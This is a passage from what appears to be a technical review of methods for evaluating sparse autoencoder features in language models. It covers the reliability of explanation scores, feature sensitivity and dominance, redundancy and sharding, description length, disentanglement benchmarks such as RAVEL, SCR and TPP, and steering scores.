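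Random sampling creates the opposite problem, because most features are inactive on almost all text. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe a feature that responds to mentions of both Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. Suppose an explanation covers only Socrates, and a researcher tests it on 3,200 random tokens. There is about a 73% chance (0.9999³²⁰⁰) that none of them activates the feature. The judge would then correctly predict "inactive" every time, and the incomplete explanation would score perfectly. Even a wrong explanation, such as "mentions of volcanoes", would score just as well if the sample contained no mentions of volcanoes.

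Including active passages on purpose can fix this, depending on how the researcher picks them. With five passages about Socrates, five about Los Angeles and ten inactive ones, the incomplete explanation gets 15 of 20 right. But if Socrates activates the feature more strongly and the researcher picks the ten strongest passages, all ten may be about Socrates, and the explanation gets a perfect score again.

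Testing on equal numbers of active and inactive passages can also make an explanation look more precise than it is. Suppose an explanation fits every active passage and 1% of the inactive ones. With 100 of each, the judge makes one mistake on average and scores 99.5%. But if the feature is active on one passage in 10,000, a million passages will contain 100 active ones and about 10,000 inactive ones that fit the explanation, so only about 1% of the passages that fit would activate the feature.

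Zhang and Wang's ranking test, DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation), avoids samples with no active passages. They set aside a feature's 20 strongest passages for writing the explanation and divide other passages into groups with high, medium and low activation. In each question, the judge ranks three passages, one from each group, by activation. There are six possible orders, so a guess is right about 17% of the time.

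To compare ranking with other tests, the researchers made 80 artificial features, each with a correct explanation and another that swapped the strong and medium cases. Ranking scored the correct explanation higher for all 80 features, a version of simulation for 67, and tests with yes-or-no answers for at most 22. Ranking therefore detects errors about strength, as the researchers intended, but this matters less to someone who only wants to know whether a feature is active.

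None of these scores directly measures whether a feature has a single meaning. The explanation "Socrates or Los Angeles" predicts the example feature perfectly, yet the feature is polysemantic. Zhang and Wang limit explanations to 15 words to discourage such lists, but short lists like this one fit.

### How well the scores repeat

If a score measures a property of the feature, it should stay roughly the same when a researcher repeats the test with different passages. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested this on about 250 features from each of two dictionaries, one for Pythia-160M and one for Apertus-8B, a larger open model. They changed one part of the procedure at a time and calculated:

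reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

If the variance between features is 0.01 and the variance of one feature's scores across repeated tests is 0.03, reliability is 0.25. By convention, 0.75 or more is good and less than 0.5 is poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when features show no consistent differences. In each cell below, the first figure is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B:

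| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The random sample of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| The collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| The model that wrote explanations | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| The wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

van der Ben and colleagues call detection the most stable score and advise against relying on fuzzing alone, since it changes when someone merely rewords an explanation. But fuzzing did better than detection when only the sample of passages changed, and all the scores did badly there. This is the most worrying result, because the choice of random sample should make no difference. A different collection of text is a less clear case, since a feature for computer code may really be harder to understand from Wikipedia.

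Averaging several samples would make the scores more reliable. Detection would need about 14 samples on Pythia-160M and 40 on Apertus-8B to reach a reliability of 0.75, according to the standard formula for repeated measurements. Most published scores are reported without a reliability check.

Averages over many features were much steadier. On Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. But the ten highest-scoring features in one random sample overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as often as chance would predict, whether ranked by simulation or detection score. A dictionary's average score is therefore informative, but a list of its most interpretable features may be largely due to chance.

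Comparisons between types of autoencoder need care even when they use average scores. When features were scored by simulation on Pythia-160M, the sample of passages accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, and the type of autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. The study used one judge and one layer of each model, so these shares may differ with other judges, layers or models. Low reliability can also mean that features differ little in how interpretable they are. Still, a small difference in scores between two papers that used different samples is weak evidence that one dictionary is better. Reliable scores are also not enough to show that a dictionary is good, since some randomly built dictionaries get high scores too.

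### Whether a feature responds to similar text

A good explanation can hide gaps in a feature. The "starts with S" feature that did not activate on "short" looked clear from the words that did activate it. A detection test would probably not reveal this gap, because it picks inactive passages at random and few of them would contain "short".

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, look for such gaps directly by measuring a feature's sensitivity, which they define as the probability that it activates on text similar to the passages that activate it. A feature that activates on watermelons in news stories and on lists of state vegetables, for example, should also activate on a new recipe for watermelon sorbet. For each feature, they collect 15 activating passages, ask GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones, and count how many of those activate the feature.

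The method uses no written explanation, so a bad explanation can't lower the score. In early trials, adding automated explanations to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some explanations were too general.

Tian and colleagues applied the test to a million-feature dictionary for Gemma-2-2B. Of the 2,061 features they could test, 1,347 had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of those 1,347 features, 82 (about 6%) responded to half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. Most features did well, although Tian and colleagues describe the result as many interpretable features having poor sensitivity.

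A feature could score poorly on sensitivity because the language model wrote unsuitable passages. To check this, people compared 62 generated passages that had failed to activate a feature with real examples that did activate it. Without knowing which kind of passage they were rating, they judged 79% of the generated passages indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real active passages used as a control. The low scores therefore seem to come from the features rather than the generated text.

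Sensitivity falls as dictionaries get wider, from an average of 0.92 to 0.94 across dictionaries with about 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 across those with a million. It fell with width in all seven types of autoencoder tested, including Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to protect general features. At a given width, dictionaries with a higher L0 had more sensitive features. Both patterns match the earlier findings on absorption.

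These averages exclude features that are too rare to supply 15 passages and those that often stop responding when the researchers shorten the passages. At a width of a million, the test excluded 79% of features. The averages therefore provide little information about rare features or those that need a long context.

### Features that dominate an activation

Averages usually give every feature equal weight, although some features are active far more often and more strongly than others. Zhang and Wang measure this with dominance, a feature's share of the total activation on one input:

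dominance of feature i = zᵢ / (z₁ + z₂ + …)

If three features are active at 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 60%, 30% and 10%. The researchers average this share over many inputs, counting it as zero when the feature is inactive. In the median dictionary, the ten most frequently active features accounted for 7.8% of activation, even though dictionaries had between about 4,000 and 131,000 features. A person who misunderstands one of these ten features will misunderstand part of the explanation for many inputs.

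In over 600 SAEs, Zhang and Wang sorted features by mean dominance, sampled from each quarter and applied their ranking test. The judge ordered the three passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% of the time for the other features, compared with 17% expected from guessing. The 2.3-point difference is small, and 65% of the SAEs showed a difference in that direction. Scores for single features are unreliable, but across so many SAEs the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

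The difference depended on the type of autoencoder:

| Autoencoder | Accuracy for the most dominant quarter | Difference from the rest, in points |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | −5.9 |
| TopK | 59.2% | −5.1 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | −4.0 |
| P-annealing | 67.1% | −3.2 |
| ReLU, trained with an L1 penalty | 60.5% | −1.1 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | +1.1 |
| Gated | 60.8% | +1.7 |

P-annealing gradually changes the L1 penalty so that it depends more on the number of active features and less on their strength. Gated autoencoders decide whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is. The effect was absent in the Gated and JumpReLU dictionaries. Zhang and Wang suspect that these had too many active features for any to dominate, since the typical Gated dictionary activated more features than the layer had dimensions. On artificial data with a controlled level of sparsity, the effect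 appeared in all 15 JumpReLU dictionaries but in only 3 of the 15 Gated ones. Too little sparsity may therefore explain the JumpReLU result, but it doesn't fully explain the Gated one.

The difference doesn't seem to come from dominant features being active more often, because a gap of about two points remained when Zhang and Wang compared features with similar frequencies. The gap also remained when explanations could run to 60 words instead of 15. Its size depended on which models wrote and judged the explanations, ranging from 3.3 to 18.8 points across four combinations tested on the same six SAEs.

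Other checks give less support. Among SAEs for three larger Qwen3 models, the dominant quarter did worse in only 42% to 50% of cases, about what we would expect if there were no effect. On two dictionaries where ranking showed a gap of about ten points, a yes-or-no test on the same features showed no gap. The dominant features may have several meanings, as Zhang and Wang think, or their strength may be harder to predict from a description of their strongest examples.

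Dominance also measures a feature's size within the dictionary's code, which may differ from its effect on the model's output. In the earlier example, direction A had most of the variance but no effect on the output. Zhang and Wang also found more duplicates among dominant features, which is a problem of independence. Their results justify reporting scores for common, strong features separately, but they don't show that the features most important to a model are generally the hardest to understand.

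### Starting from concepts already known

The tests so far start with a feature and look for a description. Researchers can also start with concepts they already know and check whether the dictionary represents them. The spelling tests for absorption did this with single letters. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) did it with a whole task. The researchers built a dictionary from known concepts and used it as a standard for SAEs.

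As in Cunningham and colleagues' experiment, the task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier research had worked out roughly how GPT-2 small does this. The model identifies the repeated name and where it occurs, then copies the other name. Makelov and colleagues therefore described each sentence by three properties: who receives the object, who gives it, and whose name comes first.

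They made one feature for each value of each property by taking averages:

feature for "Mary receives" = average activation when Mary receives − average activation over all sentences

A reconstruction is the overall average activation plus the three features that apply to the sentence. Suppose the overall average is (2, 2), the average when Mary is the recipient is (5, 2), and the average when John is the recipient is (2, 6). Subtracting the overall average gives (3, 0) as the feature for Mary and (0, 4) as the feature for John. Changing the recipient from John to Mary in the activation (3, 7) means subtracting (0, 4) and adding (3, 0), which gives (6, 3).

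The researchers used this supervised dictionary to set a standard in three tests. First, they replaced activations with their reconstructions to see whether the model could still do the task. Second, they removed the reconstructed part to see whether the model failed. Third, they edited one property, as in the example, and checked whether the model predicted the same next token as it did when given the real activation from a sentence with that change.

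SAE features need not match the three properties one to one, so the third test allowed some freedom in which features to edit. The researchers removed one active feature and added another, choosing either the pair that brought the activation closest to the target or the features whose labels best matched the desired change. They also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed, because a dictionary with one feature for every combination of recipient, giver and order could otherwise pass by replacing the whole activation at once.

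Ordinary L1 dictionaries trained on sentences from the task preserved the model's performance well but were much worse at editing than the supervised dictionary. Gated and TopK dictionaries came close to the supervised dictionary at editing, especially when the researchers chose features by their effect on the activation instead of by their labels. This suggests that the features with the clearest labels are not always the best for changing a property.

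The favourable result comes from dictionaries trained on sentences with a single template, and the TopK version had exactly three active features to match the three properties. L1 dictionaries trained on general web text did worse at preserving performance and at editing. The test therefore shows that SAEs can learn useful features for a narrow task, but not that a general dictionary will contain them. The test's main advantage is that the supervised dictionary sets an attainable standard. If that dictionary can separate recipient from giver and an SAE can't, the problem lies in the SAE, not the choice of concepts.

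Board games had offered a simpler version of this approach. In the 2024 work that introduced P-annealing, Adam Karvonen and other researchers studied models trained on records of chess and Othello games. The moves determine the position, so the researchers could compute the contents of every square and use them as known concepts. They also tested for simple strategic patterns. As Makelov and colleagues point out, concepts that make sense to a person may not be the ones the model uses. A model could play well by tracking relations between pieces that the researchers had not listed, and a feature for such a relation would not raise the score.

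### Concepts that people do not have

A test with known concepts can only give high scores to features that match its list, and automated interpretability gives high scores to features that a language model can describe briefly in words. Either may therefore give a low score to a feature that correctly represents something the model has learned but for which people have no concept. Elhage and colleagues rejected human understanding as a definition of a feature for the same reason.

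Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that imposing the properties is a central limitation of their method. They reduce the risk by choosing properties that earlier research had found in the model's own computation, and the other properties they tried did no better. Choosing properties this way requires a task that people have already analysed, so it can't be done for a behaviour that no one yet understands. Zhang and Wang note another defence of SAEs, that they are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detecting specified ones. If so, tests with known concepts measure SAEs on the task they are worse at.

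Requiring features to match human concepts still makes sense when the purpose is to explain a model to people, because an explanation no one can follow is no use to them, however accurate the feature is. Familiar concepts also make mistakes easier to spot. If a feature for words beginning with S doesn't activate on "short", anyone can see the error, but a similar gap in an unfamiliar concept would be hard to recognise.

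A low score doesn't show why a feature failed. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that made the model produce words associated with reputation. Its effect on the output was easy to describe, but its detection score was only 0.6 because the text that activated it had no simple pattern. They expect features to become harder to explain from their inputs as models become more capable, since the explanation has to approximate everything the model computed before the feature became active. A low score can also come from an unlucky sample, short passages or a weak explainer.

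Sensitivity can help find unfamiliar concepts because measuring it doesn't require a description of the feature. If a feature responds reliably to new text that fits its pattern but every explanation of it fails, it may represent something real that is hard to put into words. Tian and colleagues inspected features with high sensitivity but low interpretability scores, and found that most made sense and had scored low because of noise in the automated test. That suggests unfamiliar concepts are not the usual cause of low scores among the features they could test. But the sensitivity test excluded most of the dictionary, and it still required a language model to recognise each pattern well enough to imitate it.

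Researchers who want readable explanations can reasonably set aside features they can't describe, but deleting those features is riskier. A cut-off on interpretability scores removes meaningless features, but also badly explained ones and any features for unfamiliar concepts. The dictionary's average score rises whichever kind is removed.

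## Independence between features

A dictionary can consist entirely of features with clear descriptions and still be hard to use, for instance if three features have the same description or if changing one concept also changes another. Researchers often ask for features that are independent, or disentangled. These words cover four different properties, and each needs its own measure:

| Meaning | Measure | Ideal value |
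|---|---|---|
| Different directions | Cosine similarity between two decoder directions | 0 |
| Activity on different inputs | Inputs that activate both features, divided by inputs that activate at least one (the Jaccard overlap) | 0 |
| Explanations that add up | Extra bits needed to describe each feature's activity separately instead of all together | 0 |
| Separate interventions | Share of edits that change the target concept, and share that leave other concepts alone | 1 and 1 |

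A pair of features can pass one test and fail another. For example, two features with perpendicular directions may be active on exactly the same inputs, and two with the same direction may never be active together.

Two features with zero overlap are not statistically independent, because when one is active, the other is not. If two independent features are each active on 10% of inputs, both are active on 1% and at least one is active on 19%, so their overlap is 1/19, or about 0.05.

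Measures for a whole dictionary can also hide problems. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso averaged the similarity over all pairs of decoder directions. If each feature in a dictionary of 16,384 features had one exact duplicate, the duplicates would raise that average by only about 0.00006, because each feature has 16,383 possible partners. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) instead averages each direction's similarity to its nearest neighbour, which would give 1 here. For activity, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses the effective rank of a table of which features are active together. This is roughly the number of distinct patterns of joint activity, and it is low when a few combinations keep recurring.

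### Explanations that add up

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) calls the third property independent additivity. A set of features has this property if the explanation of several features together is approximately the sum of their separate explanations. The words "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" combine this way in "big blue bouncy ball". Without this property, people would have to study combinations of features, and a dictionary of 25,000 features has about 312 million pairs alone.

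An ordinary SAE decoder meets the condition for the reconstruction, because each active feature adds its own vector regardless of which others are active. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that people can then understand an intervention on one feature without considering the rest. This holds for the change in the activation, but the model's later layers may not respond additively. In Bushnaq's elephant example, adding only "large" or only "grey" has no effect on the elephant detector, while adding both turns it on.

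### A dictionary as a code

One argument about how to choose width and L0 combines independent additivity with the idea of treating a dictionary as a code. Suppose someone wants to send a model's activations to a friend, within some agreed error. They send the decoder once, and then for each token they send which features are active and how strongly. The total number of bits is the description length. The minimum description length principle is to prefer the shortest description that is accurate enough.

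Ayonrinde and colleagues give an approximate upper limit for each token:

bits per token = L0 × (B + log₂ width)

Here B is the number of bits used for one feature's strength, and log₂ width is the number needed to name that feature. Lowering L0 shortens the message, but keeping the same accuracy with fewer active features usually requires a wider dictionary, which makes each name longer.

They compared three codes for GPT-2 small, with B set to 7:

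| Code | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| The activation itself, with no dictionary | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| A public SAE with 25,000 features and an L0 of 65 | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| One feature for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 × (7 + 1,999) | 2,006 |

They report 13,993 bits for the last code, but they multiplied 7 by 1,999 to get that figure, whereas their formula adds the two numbers. With this corrected, the SAE still has the shortest description, but by a smaller margin. As they acknowledge, the comparison also favours the SAE because it explains only 93% of the variance, while the other two codes are exact.

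These figures leave out the decoder. The SAE's decoder has 25,000 × 768 numbers, or about 154 million bits at 8 bits each, and the bits saved over raw activations add up to that many after about 39,000 tokens. The extreme dictionary would need a direction for every possible text, so the size of its decoder would never become negligible.

### Why the sparsest dictionary can give a longer description

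Sparsity and description length can rank dictionaries differently. For example, suppose concepts A and B are each present on 10% of inputs, always at the same strength. One dictionary has a feature for A and a feature for B. Another has three features, for A alone, B alone and both together. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly.

If a feature is active on a share p of inputs, describing whether it is active takes this many bits on average:

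H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If the concepts are unrelated, both are present on 1% of inputs. The two-feature dictionary then needs 2 × H(0.10) = 0.938 bits, and the three-feature dictionary needs 2 × H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.954 bits. The table also shows a case in which the concepts often occur together:

| | Both present on 1% of inputs | Both present on 5% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Two features: L0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
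| Three features: L0 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Two features: bits | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Three features: bits | 0.954 | 0.859 |

A sparsity objective selects three features in both cases. A description-length objective selects two when the concepts are unrelated. It selects three, including one for the combination, once the concepts occur together often enough, with the threshold somewhere between 2% and 3% of inputs.

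The difference arises because this code describes each feature separately. A code that described all the features together would need the same number of bits for both dictionaries, since they carry the same information. With unrelated concepts, that number is 0.938, so describing features separately adds no bits for the two-feature dictionary and 0.016 bits for the three-feature dictionary. Minimising description length in this way selects features that are closer to statistically independent.

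However, it doesn't protect general features from absorption. In the earlier example, a general concept occurred alone on 90 of 1,000 inputs and with a specific one on 10 more. Separate features take H(0.10) + H(0.01) = 0.550 bits, while absorbing features take H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.517. For nested concepts such as "animal" and "bird", Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a code that records whether the specific feature is active only when the general one is. That takes H(0.10) + 0.10 × H(0.10) = 0.516 bits, slightly less than absorption. So the shortest code keeps the general feature intact only if the researcher builds the hierarchy into it.

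They trained BatchTopK autoencoders of different widths and L0 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, and compared those with the same error on test images. Narrow dictionaries with many active features learned small fragments of digits, while wide dictionaries with few active features learned nearly whole digits that resembled particular training images. The dictionary with the shortest description lay between these extremes, and its features looked like pen strokes that could appear in several digits.

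The researchers judged the strokes by eye, however, and trained no dictionaries on a language model. The method also takes a lot of compute, because finding the best dictionary requires training many of them. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) later used description length on DINOv3, an image model, to compare ordinary features with blocks of several directions that activate together. At a fixed level of error, the blocks needed fewer bits at every width and sparsity level, and blocks of two to four dimensions did best. Some concepts may therefore need more than one direction. A dictionary of single directions would have to split such concepts between features that people can't understand separately.

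### Five requirements and the list of concepts

Zhang and Wang start from what people want to do with a dictionary, which is to explain a model's behaviour in terms of concepts. Ideally, each concept would have exactly one feature and each feature exactly one concept. They derive four requirements from this match and add a fifth so that people can read the result:

| Requirement | Reason | Example of a failure |
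|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | No concept has two features | Two features both stand for dogs |
| Completeness | Every concept has a feature | No feature stands for dogs |
| Monosemanticity | No feature has two concepts | One feature stands for Socrates and Los Angeles |
| No dead features | Every feature has a concept | A feature never activates |
| Sparsity on each input | People can read only a short list | Thousands of clear features are active at once |

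The match also depends on the dictionary's width. If there are five concepts and four features, the dictionary must either omit a concept or use one feature for two concepts. If there are six features, it must have either a dead feature or a duplicate.

This argument assumes a definite number of concepts, but it isn't clear that there is such a number before someone lists them. One dictionary in the earlier spelling study had separate features for words that start with "l" and words that start with "L". The dictionary is redundant if the list has a single concept, "starts with the letter L". If the list has a separate concept for each case, the same dictionary matches it perfectly, and a single feature for both would be polysemantic.

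Zhang and Wang accept much of this. They say that someone must fix the concepts at a stated level of detail, and that inferring a list for a real model requires a dictionary whose width is close to the true number of concepts. But researchers would need to know that number to choose the width. A theory of atoms could avoid this circularity by deriving the list from the model itself, although people might have no names for the entries. Until then, researchers can use the five requirements to check a dictionary against a chosen list, but not to determine which list is right.

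### Near-duplicates among dominant features

Redundancy is easier to measure than completeness, because researchers can compare feature directions without a list of concepts. Zhang and Wang compare decoder directions. They explain that encoder directions would be a poor choice because two features with the same encoder would always be active together at the same strength, so training could merge them and lower the sparsity penalty. This pressure does not remove features that share a decoder direction but activate on different inputs.

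They checked this measure by comparing written explanations for about 95,000 pairs of features. Pairs with more similar decoder directions tended to have more similar explanations. The rank correlation was moderate, at 0.42, but it was positive in 130 of 136 SAEs.

They then counted two features as near-duplicates if their decoder similarity was at least 0.7. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter (those with the largest average share of total activation) had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average feature. The ratio was above 1 in 71.5% of SAEs. In SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, 26% of the ten most dominant features had a near-duplicate elsewhere in the top quarter.

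The ratio of 1.64 is relative, so it doesn't show how common near-duplicates are. "Duplicate" is also a loose term here, because a threshold of 0.7 accepts partial matches, as it did in the comparisons between dictionaries. Still, near-duplicates matter when someone explains a model by listing its strongest features, because the list may include the same direction under several names.

Zhang and Wang also examined when similar features are active. They matched pairs with similar directions to pairs with dissimilar directions (below 0.3) whose features were about as common:

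| Inputs on which the two features are active | Similar directions | Dissimilar directions |
|---|---|---|
| Largely separate | 21.6% | 80.0% |
| One set mostly inside the other | 16.1% | 1.2% |
| Nearly the same | 27.4% | 2.1% |
| Partly overlapping | 34.9% | 16.7% |

More than a quarter of the similar pairs activate on nearly the same inputs, which is the most obvious kind of redundancy. About a fifth activate on largely separate inputs. Some of these may be cases of feature sharding, in which a dictionary divides one direction among several features that activate in different contexts. For example, one feature might represent colour in sentences about women, and a second might represent it in sentences about men. An explanation would then mention whichever context applied, even if the model used only the colour.

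### Two determiner features in Pythia-160M

The most detailed example of sharding is a pair of features in a TopK dictionary with 65,536 features. One activates on "the", and the other on possessives such as "whose" and "'s". The similarity between their decoder directions is 0.74, but between their encoder directions it is only 0.21.

In a sample of 192 short texts, the first determiner feature was active 316 times and the second 57 times. They were active together 7 times, which gives an overlap of 7/(316 + 57 − 7), or 0.019. This low overlap is weak evidence of separation, because rare features seldom coincide anyway. The sample had at most 24,576 tokens. At that size, two unrelated features this common would be active together less than once on average (316 × 57/24,576 = 0.73), so the two determiner features coincided more often than chance would predict.

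To test whether the features have the same effect, Zhang and Wang wrote 20 unfinished phrases, such as "The committee's primary", and dropped two on which the possessive feature was already active. They added one feature's decoder direction to the activation at the last token of each remaining phrase and measured the change in the model's score for "aim" as the next token. They repeated this with the other feature's direction, scaled to the same length.

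The "the" feature raised the score by 0.56 on average and had a positive effect on 15 of the 18 phrases. The possessive feature raised it by 0.61 on average and had a positive effect on 16. The two features' effects across the phrases had a cosine similarity of 0.94. On average, the two features raised the score by 0.47 more than two control features that were about as common but pointed in other directions.

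This shows that both directions promote "aim" after such phrases. It doesn't show that the directions have nearly the same effect on the model's whole output, because the researchers measured only one token, which they picked after exploring the features' effects. Two sets of mostly positive numbers also tend to have a high cosine similarity. Comparing the changes to all tokens, on many kinds of text, would be a stronger test.

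Even if the effects matched everywhere, having two features might not be a mistake. Some grammars treat "the" and "whose" as one concept, determiners, while others separate articles from possessives, in which case the two directions could be similar because both words are determiners. The colour example is a clearer fault, since the contexts have nothing to do with colour.

Such related classes seem to explain some of the cases. Zhang and Wang used GPT-5.6 Sol to compare the contexts of other pairs of similar features that activate on separate inputs. The model consistently classified 15.8% of pairs as two subtypes of one class, such as "they" and "he" or "she". About half of the pairs had too little evidence to judge. In a smaller matched comparison, the model classified 13.3% of pairs with similar directions as subtypes, compared with 3.3% of pairs with dissimilar directions.

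### Training features to be more independent

Researchers have tried to reduce redundancy by adding a term to the training loss, and the term they choose determines which kind of independence they get. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalises the squared dot product between every pair of decoder directions to make interventions on one feature less likely to disturb others. This penalty would push the two determiner features apart, but also any two concepts that really share a component.

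*Beyond SAEs* (2026) penalises high similarity only between features active on the same input. The penalty targets features that could replace one another in a reconstruction. It would barely affect the determiner features, because they are so rarely active together.

A third penalty compares one feature's decoder direction with another's encoder direction. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) uses it to discourage duplicate features, such as several for "dog". If the two directions are perpendicular, running the encoder on the dictionary's output would give the second feature the same value whether or not the first had been active.

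Similar directions need not cause problems if the encoder accounts for their overlap. *From Flat to Hierarchical* describes an autoencoder that selects features one at a time, subtracting each feature's contribution before selecting the one that best fits what is left. A second feature that points in almost the same direction will fit the remainder poorly unless the activation also contains the part that distinguishes it from the first. Dictionaries trained this way have many more similar directions than ordinary ones. Low average similarity is therefore a poor goal in itself, particularly for concepts in the same family.

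### What the disentanglement tests measure

Three tests measure independence by changing features and observing the result. RAVEL edits facts about things such as cities, spurious correlation removal (SCR) removes an unwanted cue from a classifier, and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes one of several classes.

| Test | What researchers change | What counts as success | Where they look for it |
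|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | They copy feature values from one entity to another | One attribute changes and the others stay the same | The model's next token |
| SCR | They remove features linked to an unwanted concept | A biased classifier gets better at its intended task | A classifier on the activations |
| TPP | They remove features linked to one class | That class's classifier gets worse and the others do not | Several classifiers on the activations |

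Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a collection of entities with several known attributes each, including 3,552 cities with their country, language and continent. Suppose researchers want to test features for "continent". They run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replace the values of those features with the values from "Tokyo is a large city". The edit succeeds if the model now answers "Asia". They repeat the edit on "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". The final score is the average of two shares:

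score = ½ (edits that change the target attribute + edits that leave other attributes unchanged)

Changing nothing scores 0 on the target attribute and 1 on the others, for an average of 0.5. Replacing everything about Paris with Tokyo scores 1 and 0, which gives the same average. A score of 0.7 is therefore only 0.2 above the baseline.

Full success can also require the edited model to give contradictory answers. If an edit changes the country of Paris to Japan, the model should still place Paris in Europe. A model that works out the continent from the country would fail even if the dictionary had a perfect feature for each. Huang and colleagues note that some attributes may not be separable in a model, and they regard such a failure as information about how the model stores knowledge.

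SCR and TPP come from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. For SCR, they train a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so the classifier can rely on gender. They train another classifier, or probe, to detect gender, and use it to rank the features:

attribution = (decoder direction · probe direction) × (mean activation with the concept − mean activation without it)

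They remove the top-ranked features and test the biased classifier on biographies with every combination of gender and profession. The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the removal achieves. If accuracy rises from 60% to 81%, and a classifier trained without the bias reaches 95%, the score is (81 − 60)/(95 − 60), or 0.6.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs no biased data. For each class, such as a profession, researchers train a probe and remove the features that contribute most to it. If removing the nurse probe's top features lowers its accuracy by 25 percentage points and that of the other probes by 3, the gap is 22 points. A large gap suggests that different classes use different features.

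Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, adapted RAVEL to SAEs by training a mask that selects which features to copy. They argue that removing a concept is a stricter test than this kind of edit, because changing a few important features may be enough to alter an answer, while removal requires finding all the concept's features. For example, if a concept is sharded, so that two features carry the same direction in different contexts, removing one leaves the concept in place wherever the other is active.

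However, SCR and TPP don't run the rest of the model. They show that a simple classifier can no longer detect a concept in the activations, which doesn't establish that the model has stopped using the concept.

They also fail basic checks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested them on artificial data with known atoms, using a perfect dictionary of the 4,096 most common ones for comparison. With ten features removed, the perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. With 500 removed, SAEs that matched the atoms better tended to score worse (a correlation of −0.64). One plausible reason is that the test removes a fixed number of features. If a perfect dictionary needs only one feature for the unwanted concept, the other 499 removals destroy unrelated information.

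TPP scores with ten features removed barely correlated with how well an SAE matched the atoms. When Chanin removed 500 features on Gemma-2-2B, both scores fell during training, as if training made the dictionaries worse. Karvonen and colleagues had found that both scores rose on average during training, but they removed at most 50 features and studied a different layer.

RAVEL is more repeatable. When Chanin ran it five times on one SAE, the scores averaged 0.706 with a standard deviation of 0.001. He could not check it against known atoms because it needs a real language model that answers questions. Another problem, which Zhang and Wang found, is that the RAVEL score closely tracks how well the reconstruction preserves the model's loss. The rank correlation between the two was 0.97 across SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. For TPP, the correlation was 0.77 across SAEs for two models.

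Some link between RAVEL scores and faithful reconstruction is unavoidable, since no edit can succeed if the reconstruction has lost the facts about Paris. But with a correlation of 0.97, RAVEL ranks SAEs almost exactly as a faithfulness test would. Comparing only SAEs with equally good reconstructions would show how much of the score comes from separating attributes.

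## Choosing features by their causal effect

RAVEL and similar tests show whether editing some features also disturbs other concepts. Researchers can also use interventions to select features. Someone who wants a model to write about apples, or to stop giving a certain answer, needs features that change the output in that way. Training a dictionary on the model's output applies a similar criterion to the whole dictionary, while the methods below rank the features of a dictionary that is already trained.

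### Detecting a concept and producing it

A feature that detects a concept may not make the model produce that concept. The feature's encoder determines only when it is active, and its effect on the output depends on its decoder direction and on later layers. For example, in an early layer, information that the current word is "primary" mainly helps the model predict the next word, which is rarely "primary" again.

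Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model that is strongly active on forms of "primary". When they added a large amount of it while the model continued "She saw a", the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". None of the tokens that most strongly activated another feature, in layer 22, were words for hair, but adding a moderate amount of that feature made the model write about a girl with messy hair.

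### Input and output scores

To measure this difference, Arad and colleagues first list the tokens that a feature seems to promote. They use the logit lens, which applies the model's last step directly to the feature's decoder direction, skipping the layers in between. That step normally turns an activation into a score for every token. The 20 highest-scoring tokens form the list.

The input score compares the list with the text that activates the feature:

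input score = strongest-activating tokens on the list / all strongest-activating tokens

The researchers take the most active token from each of 20 to 100 sentences. If 41 of 50 such tokens are on the list, the score is 0.82.

The output score measures what happens when they increase the feature:

P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

output score = P after steering − P before steering

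The rank and probability are for the listed token that the model gives the highest probability of coming next. The prompt is always "In my experience,", and the researchers increase the feature by ten times the largest activation of any feature on that prompt.

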